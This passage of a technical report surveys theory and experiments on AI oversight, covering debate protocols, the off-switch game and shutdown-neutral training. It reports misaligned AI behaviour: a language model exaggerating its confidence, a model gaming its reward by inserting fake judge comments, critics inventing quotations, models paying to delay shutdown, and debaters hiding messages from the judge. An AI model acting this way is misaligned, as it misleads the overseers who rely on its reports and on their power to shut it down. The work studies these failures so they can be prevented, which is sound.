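| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.101 |

With a very small η, each agent's best response is to copy the other almost exactly. If both drift the same way, the difference between their actions stays the same, and neither gains much by returning to the state. So although a very small η is nearly perfect for agents that best-respond exactly, it gives almost no protection if they only nearly best-respond. An intermediate value is much safer.

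### When the agent reports its own confidence

Sometimes the overseer can't set the system's reward, because the system earns a fee whenever someone uses it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that privately learns whether it is likely to succeed at a task and then reports high or low confidence. A user, who doesn't know how able or honest the agent is, decides whether to pay it for the task or do the work herself. If she does the work herself, she doesn't learn whether the agent would have succeeded.

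They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium in their two-period game. If the user believed that every report was honest, she would blame bad luck for any failure after a confident report. The agent could then claim high confidence every time without harming its reputation for honesty.

They also put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so a poor estimate could not explain any exaggeration. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. It also exaggerated on real tasks, where it had to estimate its own accuracy.

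The model did not follow the equilibrium closely. It exaggerated in nearly every situation, but less often than theory predicts in those where the best response is to exaggerate every time. It also exaggerated more when the current fee mattered more than later ones, which it should have done when its reputation was fragile, but it did the same when its reputation was secure. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model underestimated both the user's willingness to delegate and the strength of its own reputation. Noise in its choices could also have made its behaviour less extreme than the equilibrium.

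By their calculation, even this partial exaggeration destroyed 68 per cent of what the user could have gained by delegating. About 71 per cent of that loss came from information the reports no longer contained, which even the most sophisticated user could not recover.

Suppose, for example, that a finished task is worth 10 to the user, doing it herself costs 4, and the agent charges 1. Delegating is then worthwhile if the agent's chance of success is above 70 per cent. The agent completes 90 per cent of easy tasks and 30 per cent of hard ones, and half the tasks are of each kind. If it exaggerates its confidence on 56 per cent of the hard tasks, it succeeds on about 68 per cent of the tasks it reports confidence in, so the user should ignore its reports and do everything herself. If it exaggerates on 45 per cent, it succeeds on about 71 per cent of those tasks, and she should delegate them.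 The user therefore needs to measure how much her agent exaggerates, because she can't work that out from the equilibrium.

### When the agent decides whether to ask

*The Oversight Game* gives a guarantee that depends less on exact best responses but requires strong assumptions about the agent's incentives. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks for oversight, while the human either trusts it or stands ready to oversee. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and she is ready to oversee.

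The guarantee has two conditions. First, the interaction must be a Markov potential game, in which a single function gives exactly how much either player gains or loses by changing its own behaviour. Games in which both players have the same reward meet this condition, and so do some games with mixed motives. Second, asking must be burdensome in a sense that the paper defines. If both conditions hold and the agent gains by acting alone in some state where it used to ask, the change cannot harm the human. The designer has to set the rewards and penalties so that the conditions hold.

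An imperfect agent may also stop asking even when this slightly lowers its own value, and the guarantee does not cover this case. In a potential game, the human's value changes by the same amount as the agent's, plus a term that depends only on the agent's policy. If that term doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, a mistake that lowers the agent's value by ε lowers the human's by at most ε. Small errors therefore don't cause the sudden jumps in loss that occur in the earlier schemes.

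Frequent small slips are still dangerous, because nobody can override an agent that doesn't ask. If it fails to ask in 1 per cent of dangerous situations, the chance that it acts unsupervised at least once in 100 such situations is 63 per cent.

The experiments suggest that agents can learn to ask at the right moments. In a grid world with lava, the agent's original route was unsafe, and the overseer could only pick at random among moves that avoided the lava. After training, the pair reached the goal without safety violations. In a second test, language models with 30 billion parameters played both roles in tasks with simulated tools such as smart locks, and training reduced violations. The designers chose the rewards in both tests, so the results show that the method can work with suitable incentives, but not that a system with its own aims would ask.

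### Design rules and their costs

The first rule is to avoid ties between the agent's options. In the checking example, a margin large enough for a tolerance of 0.1 lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.05, and one that also covers logit noise lowers it by 0.34. She can test which margin she needs by raising the loss from an error, as described earlier.

The second is to make good conduct obviously dominant where the system may misunderstand the rules or doubt the overseer's commitment. In the same example, this costs 0.55 more than an announced rate of checking, so it is worth using mainly for systems that fail a trial of announced checking. The overseer should first try explaining the rules more clearly, which costs almost nothing.

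The third is to keep penalties mild in situations that should never arise. On the monitor's menu, more distant extremes deter monitors with larger biases, but they also cause larger losses when the strong agent has an ε of 0.0825.

| Upper extreme | Largest monitor bias that the proposition covers | Possible loss from the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 0.10 | 0.049 |
| 1.80 | 0.178 | 0.068 |
| 3.00 | 0.667 | 0.166 |

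The human should therefore choose the mildest extreme that deters lying by a monitor with the bias she has reason to expect. A monitor with a larger bias may still gain by lying. If she has good evidence that the monitor's bias is at most 0.1 and can't rule out slips by the strong agent, she may do better to leave the extremes off the menu and accept a loss of about 0.009.

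## Debate between fallible debaters

A scheme that rewards good work needs an overseer who can recognise it, and debate is a proposal for cases in which the overseer can't. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training two AI systems to argue against each other before a human judge. The judge only has to decide which debater is right, not find the answer.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system, the proposer, writes the code. The other, the critic, claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that calls a library. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library is in use, which a person can check quickly without understanding the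 rest of the code.

The original theorem assumes that both debaters play optimally. It covers, for example, perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns, where two debaters can settle who wins from a given position by playing the game out. But if the side with the winning position makes one bad move, the judge may see it lose.

The judge's time is less of an obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time*, a 2026 paper of that title, shows that the number of times the judge must consult the transcript need only grow with the logarithm of the question's length. Much of the later theory has instead tried to weaken the assumption about the debaters. (Calculations in this section are original to this report unless they come from a named source.)

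### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had appeared in experiments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard pieces, so that both sides know the argument has a flaw but neither can find it.

Suppose the proposer claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to find that the claim is false. But the proposer divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. To refute this, the critic has to pick a range that contains one, and no known method can factor such numbers in a reasonable time. A real honest critic would therefore probably lose, even though one with unlimited computing power would win.

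*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a protocol in which the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even if its computing time is limited. The drawback is that the debaters must write out the whole argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, for the program, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of code works.

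Their own protocol, prover-estimator debate, goes back to breaking claims into pieces but lets the critic be unsure. The proposer lists sub-claims, and the critic gives the probability that each is true. The proposer then picks one, says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If the proposer named the right direction, its reward is proportional to the critic's error. In the last round, the critic's estimate is compared with a human judgement.

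Suppose the proposer hides one false sub-claim among ten, and neither side can tell which it is. The critic gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The one the proposer picks is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the proposer does the same one level down, the error is at most 0.01, so it gains very little by hiding the flaw. An honest proposer can still beat a lying critic, because the stakes rise each round and the final human judgement outweighs the earlier losses.

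A critic could also use small doubts about many sub-claims to defeat a correct argument. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with a number ρ. If each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. If ρ is 4, for example, a 1 per cent doubt about each sub-answer creates at most a 4 per cent doubt about the conclusion. A true claim with no stable argument loses, which limits the protocol's usefulness without making it less safe.

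The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. It also applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the proposer commits first and the critic's winning reply depends on the proposer's strategy. The computing power needed for that reply grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims at each step. For ten sub-claims, this factor alone is about a billion. Three of the authors found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and corrected it by redefining stability.

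The equilibrium also leaves very little room for imperfect play. Suppose the overseer wants the proposer to answer more than 95 per cent of questions correctly, with a ρ of 4 and a depth of 5. The theorem requires that neither side be able to gain as much as 0.01/4⁶, or about 2.4 millionths, by changing its strategy, although the final round alone is worth up to 1. The proposer must also know the answer to every one of its sub-claims on all but about 2.4 questions in a million.

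### Sensitive debate, step by step

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, cover the same class of problems with a simpler protocol and a stronger guarantee. It works as follows:

1. **Decomposition:** the proposer breaks its claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Its answers must imply the claim under a rule fixed in advance, such as a majority vote.
2. **Objection:** the critic calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in these answers. If the sensitivity exceeds a limit ρ, the proposer loses.
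3. **Sampling:** otherwise, the critic draws one sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation.
4. **Recursion:** the proposer defends its answer to that sub-claim in the same way. After d levels, a person judges the sub-claim that remains, and the proposer wins if the person agrees with its answer.

In their example, an AI agent doing social science claims that a statistical assumption is justified. Both sides take this to be true if most published papers on the assumption are correct and support it. The agent says that two thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so the agent lied about at least a sixth of all papers. The critic doesn't need to know which papers are bad. It draws at random from the two thirds and has a chance of at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4, of picking one the agent lied about. The sensitivity is the inverse of this,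 4.

If the agent had claimed support from only 50 of 99 papers, one bad paper could overturn the conclusion. The critic would have a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, but could still win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to a single bad paper.

An honest proposer that can stay within the limit and answers every sub-claim correctly wins every run, whatever the critic does. A proposer whose original answer is wrong loses each run with probability at least 1/ρ^d against a critic that follows the instructions. Li and colleagues therefore call honest and correct play a dominant strategy for both debaters. The critic does not have to adapt to the proposer, and the guarantee holds for each individual question.

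With a ρ of 4 and five levels, a liar may lose only 1 run in 1,024. Debate still takes far fewer human judgements than checking everything, because splitting each claim into 99 sub-claims over five levels leads to about 9.5 billion final questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only access to human judgement is through asking questions and receiving answers. When an argument has a sensitivity of at least 4 at every level and its final questions are all different, a checker that is right 90 per cent of the time needs at least 820 human judgements.

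### When the debaters slip

Honesty may be a dominant strategy here, but in a single run at five levels it can raise the proposer's chance of winning by as little as 0.1 percentage points. If winning is worth 1, a proposer with a tolerance of 0.001 may lie, and one with logit noise at λ = 5 would lie 49.9 per cent of the time.

Repeating the debate widens the margin. Li and colleagues propose a number of runs that grows with ρ^d log n, where n is the length of the question, so that a wrong answer almost certainly loses at least once. They give no other rule for combining the runs, so the calculations below assume that a single loss rejects an answer. The overseer needs 4,714 runs for a 99 per cent chance of catching the liar at five levels.

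This method still works with a careless critic, but it needs more runs. Suppose that at each level the critic wastes its choice 20 per cent of the time on a sub-claim that the proposer answered correctly, and otherwise samples as instructed. Its chance of following the lie down one level falls from 1/4 to 1/5, so it catches the liar in 1 run in 3,125. The overseer can compensate by doing about three times as many runs.

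Mistakes by an honest proposer do more damage. The guarantee that an honest proposer always wins assumes it answers correctly at every point, so the guarantee does not cover one that sometimes slips. A slip here means an unrelated mistake that loses the run. The table shows how likely a proposer is to lose none of its runs.

| Runs | Honest, no slips | Honest, slips in 0.1% of runs | Liar, no slips | Liar, slips in 0.1% of runs |
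|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 700 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 4,714 | 100% | 0.9% | 1% | 0.01% |

An honest proposer that makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of runs loses about as often as a liar that never makes one, so the overseer can learn almost nothing from a loss about whether the proposer is honest. An honest proposer cannot clear itself by explaining the mistake, because a liar can give the same explanation. For example, if the critic finds one bad paper among the two thirds, either proposer can reply that the majority still stands.

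The rule works somewhat better as a training signal. A system that makes mistakes when it is honest will presumably also make them when it lies, so honesty still earns more reward. This advantage peaks at 25 percentage points, at about 700 runs. At 4,714 runs it is less than one point, because the system almost always fails whether or not it lies. The number of runs that best catches a liar is therefore a poor choice for training a system that makes mistakes.

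If slips are rarer, the overseer can count losses instead of rejecting an answer after a single loss. Suppose the honest proposer slips once in 10,000 runs, and the overseer rejects an answer only if it loses at least five times in 10,000. She would then reject the honest proposer about 0.4 per cent of the time and accept the careful liar about 3 per cent of the time. No threshold can distinguish the two if they lose at the same rate.

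An honest proposer can make far more mistakes in a shallower debate and still pass. With one level, the critic catches the liar in a quarter of runs, so 17 runs give a 99 per cent chance of catching it at least once. Even if a single loss leads to rejection, an honest proposer that slips once in 1,700 runs will still pass 99 per cent of the time. With five levels, it can slip only once in about 470,000 runs to pass as often. The judge's mistakes also matter. At five levels, a person who wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct final answers makes an honest proposer lose about ten times as often as the liar might.

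### What a tolerant judge lets through

Some protocols allow small errors, but a dishonest debater can use the same allowance. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the version of doubly-efficient debate for questions on which human judgement is uncertain. At each step, the proposer reports the probability that the next step of the computation outputs 1. If the critic disputes a report, the judge rules against the proposer only when the report differs from a sampled estimate by at least a set amount. For the least sensitive computations, that amount is 1/600.

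The proposer can shift its reports slightly up or down to pass on information unrelated to the question, and still win. Holland and colleagues show that, even if each shift is tiny, the information passed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds and to the square of the shift, up to the full content of the hidden message. Halving the largest shift allowed would therefore cut the information per round to about a quarter, but four times as many rounds would restore the total.

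A system could use the transcript to influence what the judge believes about other matters, even if the debate reaches the correct verdict throughout. Holland and colleagues add a check for deviations that persist over several rounds. The check limits the strategy they studied but does not guarantee that the transcript contains nothing hidden.

### The debate safety case

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The argument has four steps:

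1. Debate training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the game.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first step requires what Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the system is not giving up substantial reward by leaving some behavior untried. This matters because training can reinforce only what a system tries. A system might avoid a strong counterargument because it does not want people to learn of it, and its rewards would then level off as if training had succeeded. An advantage of the guarantee is that developers need only show how much more reward the system could have gained, and do not have to define scheming.

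Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to obtain such a guarantee. One of their ideas is to freeze the proposer and continue training the critic against it. If the proposer's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. But the critic might also hold back during this training, so the test requires some assurance that it does not.

They do not give a value for ε, because the acceptable rate depends on how many bad actions the agent would need for effective sabotage. To be cautious, they treat every error as if a hostile system had chosen it. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 0.1 per cent of them are bad, an average of ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of enough bad actions for sabotage is about 0.3 per cent when sabotage takes 20 and 54 per cent when it takes ten.

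A hostile system's errors need not be independent, though. An average of 0.1 per cent would also fit an agent that behaves perfectly in 999 runs and takes only bad actions in the next. A limit on the average error therefore isn't enough for the fourth step unless something also limits the errors in each run. Continued training may help if it responds to the errors before the run ends.

As an extra check, a version of the model debates the finished paper n times, and the company uses the paper only if it is judged true every time. Suppose each debate has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound paper and a 20 per cent chance of catching a false one. With 20 debates, 36 per cent of sound papers pass, but only about 1 per cent of false ones do. The main drawback of using this strict rule as a filter is that the company loses useful papers, but using it in training would punish honest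 work.

### Learning from a judge who makes mistakes

The guarantees above mostly concern debaters that already know how to win. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters that have to learn from the judge's verdicts, some of which may be wrong. In standard online learning, where a learner sees the correct label after each guess, the learner's error rate can settle at about the rate of wrong labels. Debate is more fragile, because for some problems k wrong verdicts force on the order of k × d mistakes, where d is the number of mistakes the best learner might make with a perfect judge. If d is 10 and 1 per cent of verdicts are wrong, the debaters could be wrong on the order of 10 per cent of the time.

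Lechner and colleagues also construct a problem on which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters that cooperate to learn the right answers make at most one mistake. They suggest exploring cooperative training, but this would remove the opposition that is supposed to protect the judge. If both debaters share an aim that the overseer would reject, she needs one of them to have a reason to expose the other.

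### What debate training has achieved

Experiments have used much simpler debates than these. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge decided, and the same model learned to be both solver and critic. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress, except in a comparison that rewarded the model for matching them.

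| Source of reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain of about two points is modest, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on what happened later in training. With the judge alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The model had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or the critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training it did this in about 90 per cent of its solutions. With a critic, this behaviour did not appear and accuracy held up. This matters because an overseer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

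The critic was far from honest, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. Late in training it rarely conceded, and it often quibbled about the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. A limit of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning through length, but leaves it little room to explain a subtle error.

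When the judge could not reason before answering and had to keep its response short, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer write a rebuttal restored accuracy almost to the level of the ordinary debate. This suggests that an extra round can partly make up for a weak judge, although the rebuttals also relied on capital letters and accusations.

Kenton and colleagues also matched each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40 per cent of training, neither side was clearly still improving. This is the sort of evidence Buhl and colleagues want for a local equilibrium, but it does not show whether either side avoided a better strategy. In a separate test, Kenton's team used correct answers to train the critic. It learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth,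 so the judge may have limited performance more than the critic did.

Other results are mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which accuracy rose but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections. They also cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

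These debates don't test the recursive protocols, since they had one critique and at most one rebuttal. Before trying several levels, an overseer should measure how often correct answers lose. She can do this by mixing in questions whose answers she already knows, then use the loss rate to decide how many levels and runs her debaters and judge can support.

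## Shutdown schemes that rely on rational choice

If incentives and debate both fail, an overseer can still switch a system off, provided that it lets her. A system with almost any goal has a reason not to, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. Researchers call the task of designing systems that stop when told to, and are otherwise useful, the shutdown problem. Some proposals make a system unsure of what people want, so that it can learn something from a person who reaches for the switch. Others give it preferences under which a longer run is no better than a shorter one. Both approaches assume that the system reasons correctly from its preferences to its choices. (Calculations in this section are original to this report unless they come from a named source.)

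### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a machine that aims only to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The machine can take an action at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is worth 0 to both.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and the person knows which. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting for her decision is worth 8 on average, because she stops the action whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine with this aim never gains by bypassing a perfectly rational person, and strictly gains by waiting if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

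The machine gains from waiting because her decision is evidence of whether the action is good. If lightning triggered the switch in 20 per cent of cases, whether or not the action was good, waiting would be worth only 3.2, and the machine would do better to disable the switch.

People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, so the machine defers when e is below one third. But if it wrongly believes that the action is good with probability 0.98, it values acting at 9.4 and waiting at 9.8 − 10.2e, and it stops deferring once e exceeds about 4 per cent. If the person errs 5 per cent of the time, the machine acts without consulting her and gets 4 on average, when waiting would have been worth 7.4. Its choice is a best response to its beliefs, so a test of whether its choices were coherent would not detect the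 false belief.

A machine that is certain of an action's value defers only to a person who never errs. Sometimes we want a machine not to defer to a fallible person. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

The analysis also covers a person who follows a logit response and so errs less when more is at stake. In the example, the well-informed machine defers to her if her precision λ is above about 0.05, while the overconfident machine defers only if λ is above about 0.32. The overconfident machine would also give up less to have a perfect person decide, at most 0.4 compared with 4 for the well-informed machine.

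Wängberg and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* that a machine too unsure of what the person wants asks too often to be useful. Benavoli and colleagues study a machine that learns a person's utilities from her stated preferences. They prove that if her rationality is limited, the machine will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about those utilities. If she looks irrational only because she had to choose between options she cannot compare, the machine's estimate of her irrationality, e, will rise, perhaps past the point where it stops deferring. Developers could reduce this risk by letting raters answer that they cannot compare two options.

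### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a machine may bypass the switch even if both sides are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

In the main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she can observe whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI system can observe whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case, and not running it is always worth 0.

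| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. Her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. If the machine instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, her policy stays the same, but the average rises to 1.75 because legacy code now also runs on version 1.0.

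The machine sometimes acts without asking, and an overseer who sees only its behaviour can't tell from this whether it is serving her or has aims of its own.

If the machine could tell her which type of code it had, she could make every decision herself and they would average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if it can report everything it has observed. But in some games, giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange short messages, makes the machine defer less often under the best joint policy. An overseer therefore can't assume that learning more will always make a system defer to her more often.

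### Preferences only between runs of the same length

All these games assume that the machine shares the person's aims, but Elliott Thornley's proposal is meant to work even if it doesn't. Benavoli and colleagues report that he had earlier proved that an agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, while an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. He also argued that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

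Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to satisfy **Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories** (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens in one run of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories and lacks a preference between any two of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always picks that option and lacks a preference if it picks at random.

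Such an agent has incomplete preferences. For example, an agent that makes paperclips would rather make three paperclips in two steps than two paperclips in two steps, but has no preference between either of these and making one paperclip in one step.

Thornley argues that an agent satisfying POST (Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories) need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent never treats any run length as impossible. Allowing shutdown and resisting it therefore lead to the same possible lengths with different probabilities, and POST allows the agent to prefer one such option to the other.

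To show which one the agent prefers, he adds the condition that an agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes if it has no preference among them. For example, if a wheel decides which free ice cream you get and you don't prefer any flavour to another, you wouldn't pay a dollar to make one flavour more likely.

These conditions imply what Thornley calls **Neutrality**. Suppose two options, X and Y, could lead to the same run lengths. If the agent likes what it would get from X at least as much as what it would get from Y for each of these lengths, and prefers what it would get from X for at least one, then it always chooses X over Y. Thornley earlier called a similar condition Timestep Dominance, so we can call Y timestep-dominated.

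In his example, an agent that cares only about paperclips learns that people want to shut it down. Resisting makes an early shutdown less likely but leaves the agent with one fewer paperclip.

| | Allow shutdown | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the run lasts one step | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that the run lasts two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips if it lasts one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it lasts two steps | 3 | 2 |
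| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each of the two lengths of time it might run, finds that resisting would mean one fewer paperclip in each case, and allows shutdown. Both agents have the wrong aim, but neutrality makes it possible to shut the second one down.

When there are more than two options, Thornley assumes that the agent never picks an option if it prefers another available one, and that it picks at random among the rest. So the agent never resists shutdown if, for each way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown timestep-dominates it. He thinks this condition holds in almost all situations, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used to pursue its goals.

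He discusses two exceptions. The agent might block its off switch by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on top of it. Having several separate switches would make this unlikely to matter. The agent might also treat successful resistance as evidence of its own power. Suppose that, given a run of two steps, it expects ten paperclips if it resists shutdown and three if it allows it. Resisting is then no longer timestep-dominated.

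Thornley replies that resisting with very little effort and surviving would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the agent would expect 11 paperclips in that case, so it would make only a token effort and raise its chance of a longer run by 0.01 percentage points. This reply depends on the agent reliably choosing the option worth 11 over the one worth 10. If the gap were very small, a nearly rational agent might make the larger effort.

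### What a small tolerance undoes

Exact neutrality protects the overseer however little the agent would lose by resisting, but an agent that is only nearly neutral may ignore small losses. Suppose resisting would lose the paperclip agent 0.01 paperclips at each trajectory length, and the agent reliably avoids an option only if the loss exceeds 0.05 paperclips. The agent may then resist even though resisting is timestep-dominated.

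Its preferences don't favour resisting either, so a small flaw in its training could determine whether it resists. The last column of the table shows how large that flaw would have to be. It describes an agent that gives some weight to expected paperclips, the quantity an ordinary maximiser would maximise, and the rest to the average number of paperclips across the two lengths. The probabilities are the same as in Thornley's example.

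| Cost of resisting at each length | Exactly neutral | Tolerance of 0.05 | Logit, λ = 5 | Weight on expected paperclips at which the agent starts to resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Allows | May resist | Resists 49% of the time | 0.6% |
| 0.06 | Allows | Allows | Resists 43% of the time | 3.8% |
| 1 | Allows | Allows | Resists 0.7% of the time | 62.5% |

Neutrality training would have to remove more than 99 per cent of the agent's ordinary interest in a longer run if the cost were 0.01, but only half if the cost were 1.

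The less an agent loses by resisting shutdown, the less likely training is to correct the resistance, as with other small losses. Thornley's argument that resisting almost always involves some loss is therefore not enough for a nearly neutral agent, because the loss must also be larger than the agent tolerates.

Thornley suggests several ways to make resisting shutdown less worthwhile for an agent. Developers could make resisting use up more of the agent's resources, train the agent to dislike resisting, or pledge to stop supporting or trading with agents that resist. He notes that even a weak and patchy dislike would make resisting somewhat less worthwhile. But for an agent with a tolerance of 0.05, a dislike worth 0.03 would achieve nothing by itself, and a patchy dislike would be absent in some situations.

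Benavoli and colleagues propose a more drastic margin, in which obeying a shutdown instruction takes absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so no gain in those tasks can outweigh it. A finite tolerance would then make no difference. But the scheme would not prevent slips such as failing to notice the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this absolute priority is hard to learn from data on people's preferences, because whether a person wants the agent to shut down depends on what she has just told it. A network that instead learned a large but finite penalty for disobeying would still resist shutdown if the gain from resisting were large enough.

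### Training agents not to care how long they run

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), a reward for training agents to satisfy POST. DReST gives the agent less reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length.

A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds, choosing a short or a long run in each. Its reward for a round is the share it collects of the coins available in a run of that length, multiplied by 0.9 for each earlier round in which it chose the same length. An agent that collects every available coin earns 6.5 in total if it always chooses the long run, and 8.0 on average if it tosses a fair coin each round to choose the length. An agent that can't remember its earlier choices can't earn more than 8.0 on average.

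The researchers score agents in two ways. The neutrality score measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the possible lengths:

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(L = l) × log₂ Pr(L = l),

where Pr(L = l) is the probability that the run has length l. With two lengths, the score is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90 per cent of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The usefulness score is

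Usefulness = Σ Pr(L = l) × (coins collected at length l / most coins possible at length l),

with both coin counts averaged over chance events. An agent that chooses each length half the time, and collects every coin in short runs but only half of them in long runs, scores 0.75.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues tested simple agents in gridworlds, where they move around a small board collecting coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned to be useful and neutral.

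In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to deep-network agents and two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On test problems, the deep-network agents were 11 or 18 per cent more useful than agents trained with an ordinary reward, depending on the training algorithm. The language models came close to the maximum on both scores.

An agent with a high neutrality score may still give something up for a longer run. An agent that acted at random could also score 1, and it would make that trade about half the time. So Cullen and colleagues also put the language models in unfamiliar situations where they could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

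| | Before DReST | After DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average probability of paying | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Llama: average probability of paying | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Qwen: share of prompts where paying is the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Llama: share of prompts where paying is the likeliest choice | 0.53 | 0.00 |

With exact neutrality, all these figures would be zero. After training, the most likely choice was almost always to leave shutdown alone, but Qwen would still pay in about 30 per cent of cases if the software sampled its answers. When answers are this short, an overseer could prevent most of these payments by always taking the most likely answer. That would help less with an agent that reasons at length before it acts.

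These results are encouraging for small models, but an overseer would also want to know whether the rate falls as the penalty for resisting grows. If it stays near 30 per cent, a larger penalty won't protect her.

### Thorstad's objections and the replies

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts both that the problem is as hard as Thornley suggests and that POST's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. He focuses on whether we could stop an agent whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

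His main objection to Thornley's earlier theorem is that it considers an agent nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, yet drop it when told to. Likewise, an agent that would rather keep running may prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing to run would do harm, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

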